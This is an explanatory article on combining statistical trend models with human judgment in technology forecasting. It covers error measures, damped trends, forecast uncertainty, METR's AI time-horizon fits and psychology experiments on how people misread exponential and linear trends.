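# Combining statistical trend models with human judgment to forecast technology

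## Trend models, human judgment and the errors of each

Technology forecasting means predicting how some measurable feature of a technology will change, such as the price of a solar panel or the number of electric cars on the road. Companies and governments need these forecasts when they plan factories, power grids or laws that will take years to have an effect. A forecaster can use past data, the judgment of people who know the field, or both. Researchers have tested ways of combining the two since the 1980s, mostly on sales, company earnings and economic statistics, so much of the evidence comes from outside technology.

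A trend model (the older word is extrapolation) is a statistical rule that forecasts a quantity from its own past values. A simple one adds last year's increase again, and an even simpler one repeats the last observed value. Analysts often use this no-change forecast as the baseline that other methods have to beat (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, 2021). A judgmental forecast is one that a person makes, with or without looking at data. For example, an engineer might study a chart of battery prices and then estimate the price in 2030.

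An engineer may have information that is missing from the data. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, list recent events whose effects have not yet reached the data, past events that will not recur, and coming events without precedent in the series. A battery engineer might know that last year's price spike came from a fire at one supplier, or that a large plant opens in spring. A trend model lacks this domain knowledge, but it produces the same forecast from the same numbers, whether they represent costs or revenues. People with a stake in the outcome are less even-handed. Armstrong and Collopy describe a product manager who interprets an upturn in sales as the start of lasting growth and an equally large downturn as temporary.

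People also see patterns in noise. A series of purely random steps will produce long runs upward or downward, and the textbook chapter *Human judgment* warns that viewers readily mistake these runs for trends. The chapter also says that people can spot when two causes matter only in combination, a skill that doesn't depend on inside information. Ten candidate causes make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, which is a lot for a statistical model to sort through. Some information that only a person could once take into account can now be modeled. Sales promotions used to be a standard example, and good models now include them as data.

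Some questions have no usable data series. A very novel product has no sales history, and a war or a new law can make the old numbers irrelevant. People can still offer a forecast in such cases, and the think tank IFP, in *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, counts this wider range as a clear human advantage. Where data exist, neither people nor models always forecast better. Zellner and colleagues reviewed 288 sources and concluded that the better method depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the data.

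### Three shapes of growth

A trend model must assume a shape for the trend, and three shapes are common in technology. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year. Saturating growth looks exponential at first, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling. In the table, all three series start at 100 and reach 150 after one year, and the saturating series has a ceiling of 1,000.

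| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (+50 a year) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Exponential (×1.5 a year) | 100 | 150 | 225 | 506 | 1,139 | 2,563 | 5,767 |
| Saturating (ceiling 1,000) | 100 | 150 | 219 | 414 | 641 | 818 | 919 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the exponential series | 2.00 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.70 | 3.06 | 3.41 | 3.76 |

The saturating series follows the logistic curve, the most familiar S-shaped formula. On this curve, the ratio of the part of the ceiling already reached to the part still missing grows by the same factor every year. Here the ratio is 100 to 900 at the start and 150 to 850 a year later, so the factor is 1.588.

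The bottom row shows why analysts like to plot exponential growth on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the one from 1,000 to 10,000. If a quantity starts at *a* and grows by a fraction *g* each year, its value after *t* years is *a*(1 + *g*)^*t*. Its logarithm is log *a* + *t* log(1 + *g*), which is a straight line in *t*. In the table, the logarithm rises by 0.176 a year. The linear series flattens on the same scale because adding 50 is a 50% rise in the first year but only 9% in the tenth.

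After two years, the exponential series is at 225 and the saturating one is at 219. Ordinary measurement error would hide a gap that small, but by year ten the exponential series is more than six times as large. A forecaster in year two therefore cannot tell from the data alone which curve the growth is following, and also needs to know what drives it and what might stop it.

### Two opposite errors

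Status-quo anchoring is forecasting too little change because the forecaster starts from the present state and adjusts too little from it. Suppose a city has 1,000 electric delivery vans, the number has grown by half every year, and the chargers and orders for further growth are already in place. A city official asked to forecast the number in three years starts from 1,000, adds 400 because that seems generous, and answers 1,400. If the vans kept growing in number at the same rate, the city would have 3,375.

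Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2018), in *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy*, asked people to forecast real series with no trend. Each point was independent of the one before, so the best forecast was the average of the series, but the participants' forecasts lay too close to the last point. This habit slightly reduces accuracy in a flat series, but in a fast-growing one it leads to forecasts that are too low, an error that recurs in forecasts of AI progress. In a related habit, trend damping, people draw a visible trend flatter than it is in the data.

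Naive extrapolation means extending a past growth rate without asking whether its causes will last. (Confusingly, the no-change baseline is also called the "naive forecast", though it assumes no growth.) Suppose a town of 10,000 homes has 1,000 fibre-optic connections one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. A consultant extends the doubling by two years and forecasts 16,000 connections, more than there are homes. The arithmetic is right, but the consultant never asked whether the doubling could last. It had depended on a large stock of unconnected homes close to the cable.

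A person can commit either error, and so can the builder of a model, since the no-change forecast has status-quo anchoring built in.

### Scoring forecasts

To find out which error does more damage, an analyst has to compare forecasts with outcomes. Most technology forecasts are single numbers, called point forecasts. The absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 8 give an error of 2. The percentage error divides that distance by the outcome, here 2/8 or 25%, which lets the analyst compare errors across series measured in different units.

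Averages of these errors can hide a bias. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, the outcome alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is unbiased because its errors cancel out, but it is off by 1 every time. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always too low, yet its errors are half as large. A forecaster who is consistently too low may therefore have the best score of all the forecasters, and a simple correction would improve it further.

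Percentage error is larger for a forecast that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor, which matters a great deal for fast growth. If the numbers in the first example are swapped, so that the forecast is 8 and the outcome 10, the error falls from 25% to 20%. The gap is much wider for tenfold misses. A forecast of 100 for an outcome of 1,000 is 90% off, while a forecast of 1,000 for an outcome of 100 is 900% off. A positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, so ranking people by average percentage error rewards those who guess low, which on a growing series means those who anchor on the status quo. Comparing base-10 logarithms removes this bias, because both tenfold misses then count as one unit. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, add that percentage errors are infinite or undefined when the outcome is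 zero. They recommend dividing each error by the average error of the no-change forecast on the earlier data, so that a value below 1 means the error was smaller than that baseline's average.

Other forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that battery packs will sell below some price by the end of next year. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the price falls far enough and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

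Squaring the errors means that analysts get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. If the score used absolute errors instead, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and the false claim of certainty only 0.30, which is why Kolassa rejects that version in *The Brier score and its decomposition*.

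The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted exactly this property, because weather forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. In Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones in common use now.)

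A Brier score means little on its own. Kolassa splits it into three parts: how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, and how difficult the questions are. In his example of 64 forecasts, the total is 0.199. Difficulty contributes 0.249, telling likely from unlikely events subtracts 0.061, and mismatched probabilities add 0.012. Since difficulty can outweigh the other two parts combined, it makes sense to compare a model and a person only on the same questions.

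### Five ways of joining them

Armstrong and Collopy's review is still a good guide to the ways of combining judgment with statistical models. They found 47 empirical studies, nearly all published after 1985, and sorted them by the stage at which forecasters use judgment. Their running example is the price of chromium, as a forecaster would have seen it in 1980.

| Procedure | What happens with the chromium price |
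|---|---|
| Revised judgment | An expert writes down a price, then sees an extrapolation and may change the figure |
| Combined forecast | Expert and model forecast separately, and a formula joins the two numbers |
| Revised extrapolation | The model forecasts first, and the expert then changes its number |
| Rule-based forecast | The expert states which way known causes push the price, and written rules use the answer to weight several simple extrapolations |
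| Econometric forecast | The expert chooses the causes, and regression on past data estimates how strongly each one moves the price |

Experts who revise their own forecasts tend to make them more accurate, but by less than they could. In one experiment, 14 people forecast ten series, then produced extrapolations and corrected their forecasts, which improved. In another, participants stuck to their first answer even after seeing how inaccurate it had been. Combining forecasts by formula avoids this problem. In three of the studies, it cut the error by roughly 5%, 7% and 16% compared with the average or typical component forecast. It is harder to beat the better of the two component forecasts.

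Revising the model's output is the most common procedure and the one Armstrong and Collopy trust least. In a survey of 96 US corporations, about 45% of forecasters said that they always adjusted their statistical forecasts, and 9% said that they never did. The results of these revisions are mixed. Experts who revised forecasts for arts performances moved 12 of 15 in the right direction, but made such large changes that average accuracy did not improve. In a survey of 45 managers at one conglomerate, 64% believed that forecasts were frequently politically motivated. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on a language model, that revises the statistical baseline in place of a person. The agent has a restricted set of actions and must back them with evidence.

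The price of chromium illustrates how a rule-based approach can use judgment to correct a trend forecast. In 1980 Julian Simon offered to bet that the real price of any natural resource would not rise. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted and picked five metals, including chromium, over ten years. Their prices had been climbing, and a standard trend model extrapolates the chromium series to a steep further rise. But better prospecting, cheaper extraction and substitutes had pushed metal prices down over the long run, and those causes were still operating. A rule-based forecast that included this judgment rose briefly and then fell. Simon won on all five metals. The case is weak evidence, because a colleague of the two reviewers produced the rule-based forecasts years after the result was known. A comparison on 126 annual economic series is stronger evidence. The rules were more accurate than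 equal-weights averaging at horizons of one to six years, with the largest gains where domain knowledge was good and the long-term trend was strong. However, Armstrong and Collopy had devised the method themselves, so they were not neutral judges of it.

Across the 47 studies, combining judgment with statistical methods generally improved forecasts when the experts had domain knowledge and the series had a significant trend. Structuring the judgment also helped, by asking experts specific questions, fixing any weights in advance and recording changes. Forecasts got worse when experts were biased or made unstructured adjustments. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that judgment helps most as an input to a statistical method, less as a separate forecast and least as a revision of the model's output, which is how companies usually use it.

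Their advice for forecasting a technology series depends on what the expert knows. If the history is erratic and nobody has firm information about the future, simple procedures do at least as well as elaborate ones, and an equal-weights average is the benchmark. If the expert knows of causes that will change the trend, rules or an econometric model can use that knowledge. They also found that experts are better at judging a quantity's current level than how far it will move, so they would give the statistical method more weight as the expected change grows. That suggests asking an engineer for today's true battery price and relying mostly on the data for its rate of change, unless the engineer can name a specific reason for a break in the trend.

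These matches between procedure and situation are partly conjecture. Many of the studies did not report their conditions, and Armstrong and Collopy say there was little direct evidence, outside rule-based forecasting, on how conditions affect accuracy. Later work has not supplied that evidence. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* again finds that combining human and machine forecasts often improves accuracy. The unsolved problems it lists include how far people should trust the machine and what to do when the two forecasts are correlated. Correlation matters here because an expert who has already studied the trend line adds less new information to the average. All five procedures except econometric forecasting also need an extrapolation, and a poor one weakens every later step.

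## Building the trend forecast

A forecaster first has to choose a data series that measures the quantity being forecast. Long records exist for the price of solar modules, but a module is only one part of a solar installation. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of the other parts had fallen more slowly, so a module trend would exaggerate the fall in the cost of solar electricity. The unit also has to stay comparable over time. A kilowatt-hour is much the same product from decade to decade, but television sets have improved so much that a series of their prices leaves out much of the progress.

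The best-known AI series, from the nonprofit METR, is easy to misread. METR tests AI systems and estimates a time horizon for each one, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the AI can work alone for two hours. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the series would be a poor basis for a forecast about legal work.

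It is best to choose the start date of the data before fitting any model, because a forecaster who tries several dates will be tempted to keep the one that gives the expected answer. Farmer and Lafond compared technology cost forecasts based on 4 to 16 past yearly changes, and the forecasts that used more changes had smaller errors. That favors using all the data that measure the same thing, unless the forecaster can name a reason the older years no longer apply, such as a new production method.

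The third choice is the scale. Growth with no known ceiling belongs on a logarithmic scale. A score with a ceiling, such as the share of test questions that an AI answers correctly, belongs on a logit scale. The logit of a score *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and it turns a logistic curve into a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A line through the raw scores reaches 80% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after. A line through the logits quadruples the ratio of right to wrong answers each year, from 1:4 to 1:1, then 4:1 and 16:1, so it forecasts scores of 80% and 94%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, plot AI success rates against release date in this way, with a separate curve for each length of task. The transformation assumes that the ceiling is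 100%. If the answer key has mistakes, the true ceiling is lower and the forecast will be too high near the top.

### Three trend models

Once the series is on the right scale, three simple models are enough for most needs. In the table, *y* is the latest value on that scale, *d* is the average change per period, and *k* is the number of periods ahead. The last three columns show each model applied to a series that is now at 1 and has been doubling every period.

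| Model | Forecast *k* periods ahead | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk with drift | *y* + *kd* | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Damped trend | *y* + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*k*)*d*, with φ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 11.9 |

A random walk with drift is a series in which each value equals the last one plus a constant drift and a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the drift once per period. Over *m* past changes, the estimated drift is (last value − first value)/*m*. The values in between cancel out, so an unusual first or last year can distort the estimate. The common alternative is to fit a straight line to all the points by regression and extend it. If the latest value is above the line, the regression forecast falls back toward the line, while the random walk forecast keeps the gain. Farmer and Lafond found that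 the random walk was more accurate on average for technology costs, especially at short range.

The damped-trend model multiplies the expected growth by a damping factor φ in every period. In base-2 logarithms, the example series has a drift of 1. Without damping, it gains 5 units in five periods and reaches 32 times its starting level. With a factor of 0.8, it gains 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 2.69 units and reaches about 6.4 times its starting level. Growth falls from 74% in the first period to 25% in the fifth.

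Damping also sets a ceiling on the forecast. The sum of the powers of φ never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 for a factor of 0.8, so this forecast can never pass 2⁴, or 16, times the starting level. Raising the factor to 0.9 lifts the five-period forecast to 13 times the starting level and the ceiling to 512 times. On a fast-growing series, a forecaster who picks φ by feel is therefore in effect picking the forecast.

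### Testing the damped trend on held-out data

Forecasters can choose between such models by hiding the last part of the series, fitting each model to the rest, and comparing its forecasts with the hidden values. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested the damped trend this way on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. They hid the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one.

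Their model keeps a running estimate of the level *S* and the trend *T*, and updates both when a new observation *X* arrives:

new *S* = α*X* + (1 − α)(old *S* + φ × old *T*)

new *T* = γ(new *S* − old *S*) + (1 − γ)φ × old *T*

The weights α and γ control how quickly the estimates respond to new data. Gardner and McKenzie had a computer choose α, γ and φ for each series by minimizing the squared error of one-step forecasts on the data they had not held out. Steady trends produce a φ near 1, which means almost no damping, while erratic trends produce a lower φ.

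Over all horizons, the mean percentage error was 16.2% with a damped trend and 18.1% with a straight-line trend in the same model. The gap was small one step ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger at twelve steps (16.7% against 19.9%), because straight lines tended to overshoot. The median errors were closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%. Percentage errors favor low forecasts, so the measure probably gave damping a slight advantage on rising series.

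This result applies less strongly to technology, where most series are yearly and have strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie reported results by type for a subset of 111 series, 20 of them yearly and most of those with a strong trend. On the yearly series, the fitted model damped only about a fifth of the trends and was about as accurate as the straight line. The gains came from quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were far more erratic. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a rival system that damped every trend, produced long-range forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong. Gardner and McKenzie worked on the raw scale, where an undamped trend adds the same amount each period. They did not test damping on exponential growth, though they thought an exponential trend "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. On this evidence, the forecaster should estimate φ from the data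 when there are enough points. Ten yearly points are too few, so heavy damping would then need a reason from outside the series.

### How the error grows with the length of the forecast

A single number is of little use to a planner who does not know how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond worked out the likely error of a drift forecast for the logarithm of a technology's cost. Suppose that each year's random shock has variance *s*². A forecast *k* years ahead goes wrong in two ways. The shocks of the coming *k* years add up, and their sum has variance *ks*². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* past changes, so the estimate has variance *s*²/*m*. Projecting it *k* years ahead multiplies the mistake by *k* and its variance by *k*². The expected squared error is the total:

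*s*²(*k* + *k*²/*m*)

With ten past changes, this comes to 1.1*s*² for one year ahead, 20*s*² for ten years and 60*s*² for twenty. Accumulated shocks account for most of the error until the forecast horizon exceeds the period covered by the data, after which the uncertain drift accounts for more. The forecaster must also estimate *s* from the same few changes. Allowing for that multiplies the result by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.15 for sixteen.

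To test the formula, they collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer. For each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six years of data available up to that point. This method, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

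The cause appears to be that shocks persist. A year of unusually fast improvement tends to come before another one, so good and bad years cancel out less than they would in a pure random walk. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ (theta) of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The expected squared error, before the allowance for estimating *s*, becomes

*s*²[(1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²)(*k* + *k*²/*m*) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

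which reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero. A value of 0.63 reproduced the observed errors at nearly all ranges. They chose that value to match those errors, however, and a weighted average of direct estimates from the individual series was only 0.25, which gave errors that were too small.

The solar forecast shows how large the uncertainty is. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt. The logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year over 33 yearly changes, with shocks of 0.15. If that rate continues for 17 years, the forecast price in 2030 is about $0.15, which is the median rather than the mean because the forecast is converted back from logarithms. With θ at 0.63, the 95% range runs from about $0.02 to about $1.20. The chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with about 1% if θ were zero.

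In the same data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The rate of improvement and the size of the shocks were both about 0.02 a year for milk in the United States, and both above 0.8 for DNA sequencing. A range borrowed from a slow-moving technology will therefore be too narrow for a fast one. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than the forecast, although few series were long enough to check this. The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept those that had improved over their whole record and dropped, among others, nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through a record does not know whether the technology will have improved by the end of it.

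Adding data on what drives costs may not improve the forecast much. Wright's law, an older rule, predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. In the follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those based on the time trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

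### How METR fits the AI time horizon

A solar price is something that a forecaster can look up, but an AI time horizon is itself an estimate. METR's trend therefore takes two fits. The first uses about 230 tasks, each with a length based on how long skilled people took to finish it or, where METR had no usable timings, on an expert's guess. An AI attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the chance *p* of success on a task of length *t*:

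*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6. Because some tasks are near-copies of each other, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. To get a range of estimates, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

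The second fit is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when released. The slope gives the doubling time. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the line in METR's original study had an *R*² of 0.98, meaning that release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. Almost any steadily growing series gives a similarly high *R*², which measures only the fit to past data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, provides a better check by fitting the trend to earlier models in METR's data and comparing it with later ones. It also gives a range for the trend by resampling the models 10,000 times, though this leaves out uncertainty about the tasks.

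In March 2026, prompted by a mistake in its fitting code, METR published a note on how much the results depend on its modeling assumptions. The code had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note then examined other modeling choices that would have been just as reasonable as METR's.

| What METR varied | Effect on the 50% horizon |
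|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; little change for most others |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Most of these changes left the estimates inside METR's published ranges, mainly because the ranges were so wide. The effects were largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured. Few tasks were long enough to challenge it, so the long end of its curve depended heavily on results at the short end. METR showed this by recalculating the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12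 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

METR also tested the alternatives on families of tasks that it had left out of the fit, and giving all models the same slope worked best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in October 2026, when the shared slope beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 accuracy scores. They then improved on the shared slope by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart.

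The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty about human working times through both of METR's fits. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies all horizons by a similar factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale but barely changes its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

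### Signs of a bad baseline

METR's series also shows most of the warning signs a forecaster should look for before relying on a trend. One is a small number of data points. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the new trend rested on 11 frontier models. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May it was labeling any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models measured above that limit out of its fit, which removes unreliable data but also the points most likely to show a speed-up.

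A change in the measure can alter the trend even if the technology has not changed. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. With estimates lower for old models and higher for new ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the set of models also changed slightly. METR changed the measure again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The safest response to such a change is to remeasure the old models on the new tasks. METR did this for 14 of 33 models in January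 and kept the old estimates for the three earliest models in its long-run trend.

A series made up only of records needs similar care. It can never fall, and a year without a record adds no point to the chart, so a slowdown doesn't show until the next record. If the measurements are noisy, some records will also be partly due to luck. The gaps between records depend partly on who was measuring. METR, for example, has limited staff and skips some releases, and in the summer of 2026 it had no published horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster can guard against this by plotting all the models and checking whether typical models are improving as fast as the best ones.

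A trend forecast can change greatly with the start date chosen for the data. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days if the line began in 2019, every 131 days if it began in 2023 and every 89 days if it began in 2024. Over one year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Cotra (2026) describes forecasting under this uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40. The rate since 2024 would have implied more than 80 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low. When two defensible start dates give such different results, the forecaster should report both results and state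 a range wide enough to include them.

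## How people misread a trend on a graph

A forecaster can also extend a series by eye, without a model. To test how well this works, psychologists show people the start of a series, ask them for later values and compare the answers with the rule that generated the series.

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran influential experiments on exponential growth in 1975. A typical series from this line of research is an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 a year, so after five more years at that rate it reaches 22,026. People who estimated this value by intuition gave figures far below it.

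Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarize the 1975 results with a formula. When a series multiplied by e^*b* each year, people continued it as if the yearly multiplier were *w*e^(*fb*), where *w* is their willingness to name large numbers and *f* is the fraction of the true exponent they take into account. For most people, *f* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The index above has a *b* of 1, so with *w* at 1 the formula gives forecasts of about 400 from the numbers and about 180 from the graph. Asking people to forecast one year at a time did not help, because they applied the same low multiplier at every step.

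Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected that nobody had told the participants what rule generated the numbers. Many curves pass close to five points, so 22,026 was not the only defensible answer. Keren's 1983 experiment largely avoids this objection. He told Canadian participants that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation was 70% a year and would stay there. The price 13 years later should be about $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. Jones thought people were extending a quadratic curve, which rises much more slowly and gives $55.40. Israeli participants, who had lived through high inflation, made higher forecasts than the Canadians.

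Extra data points can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. Some saw 3, 20 and 148, for example, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Forecasts from three numbers were about three times as high as forecasts from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighboring values, which shrink as points are added. An analyst who replaces yearly figures with quarterly ones might therefore lower readers' forecasts, although this experiment used printed numbers, not graphs.

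### Trend damping

People also misjudge straight-line trends. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation on the graph, and compared their forecasts with those of a simple regression. The students damped the trends, forecasting below the regression when the trend rose and above it when the trend fell. The width of their confidence intervals depended heavily on the trend and too little on the randomness, which should matter most. The amount of randomness did not significantly affect how their forecasts compared with the regression, whereas Eggleton (1982), in *Intuitive time-series extrapolation*, had found heavier damping in noisier series.

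Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People may start from the last point and adjust too little, which is status-quo anchoring. They may forecast something closer to the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment. Or they may have learned from everyday experience how fast things usually grow, and adjust every trend toward that rate.

These explanations predict different errors. Someone who moves too little from the last point will draw every trend too flat or, at best, correctly. Someone who drifts toward the average trend in the session will draw shallow trends too steep, but should not make this error when forecasting only one series. Someone who has adapted to the trends of everyday life will flatten steep trends and steepen shallow ones, even when forecasting only one series.

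In the first experiment, Harvey and Reimers analyzed online forecasts from 662 people. Each person saw graphs of a company's past sales, with 50 points per graph, and clicked where they expected the next eight to fall. Some curves were speeding up and others were slowing down. People's forecasts were too low for the accelerating curves, as expected, but too high for the most strongly slowing ones. Harvey and Reimers call this second error anti-damping, and staying too close to the last point cannot explain it. Both errors were larger when the points were noisier. Two of the curves appeared in both versions of the experiment, and people forecast higher values for them when the other curves in the session were steeper.

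In the second experiment, people saw straight lines and earned bonuses for accuracy, in case those in the first had not been trying. Each of the 243 people in the analysis saw either the shallower set of lines or the steeper set, and two lines were in both. The table gives the average slopes they drew, in pixels per time step.

| True slope | Drawn slope, low noise | Drawn slope, high noise |
|---|---|---|
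| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 3.8, seen with shallower lines | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8, seen with steeper lines | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People drew the steepest line 13% too shallow when there was little noise and 21% too shallow when there was a lot. They drew the shallowest line up to twice as steep as it was. They were close to correct on the line with a slope of 2.2.

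Forecasts drifting toward the session's average could still explain all of these results, so in the third experiment each person forecast only one series. The 965 people in the analysis again made forecasts that were too flat for straight and accelerating trends, and slightly too steep for slowing ones. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people had adapted to the growth rates they encounter in life, including those in an experiment's other graphs. In the third experiment, people also forecast higher values when the graph was labeled as profits than when it was labeled as losses.

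The case for adaptation is weaker than it looks, because the two rejected explanations could work together. Anchoring on the last point could flatten the single series, while the session's average could steepen the shallow lines in the other experiments. Only the anti-damping in the third experiment rules out this combination, and that result depends on how many extreme answers the researchers exclude. It was statistically significant under their usual rule (*p* = 0.006), but not when they kept everyone or removed only the most extreme answers. The damping of straight and accelerating trends held up in all three cases.

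### When damping helps and when it hurts

Whatever its cause, damping is often sensible for business data. Sales growth tends to slow as a product runs out of new customers, and Harvey and Reimers cite similar slowdowns in populations, energy use and the spread of technologies. Gardner and McKenzie found that damping also improved statistical forecasts, and a later forecasting competition with 3,003 real series confirmed the gain. In most laboratory studies, however, researchers construct trends that continue unchanged, so participants who expect a slowdown score badly even though the same habit would work well on real sales figures.

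Drawing a trend too shallow causes much larger errors when the series keeps doubling. If a forecaster extends such a series on a logarithmic chart with a slope 13% too shallow, the forecast will be 36% too low after five doublings and 59% too low after ten. On a straight-line series, the forecast increase would be 13% too small however far ahead the forecast goes.

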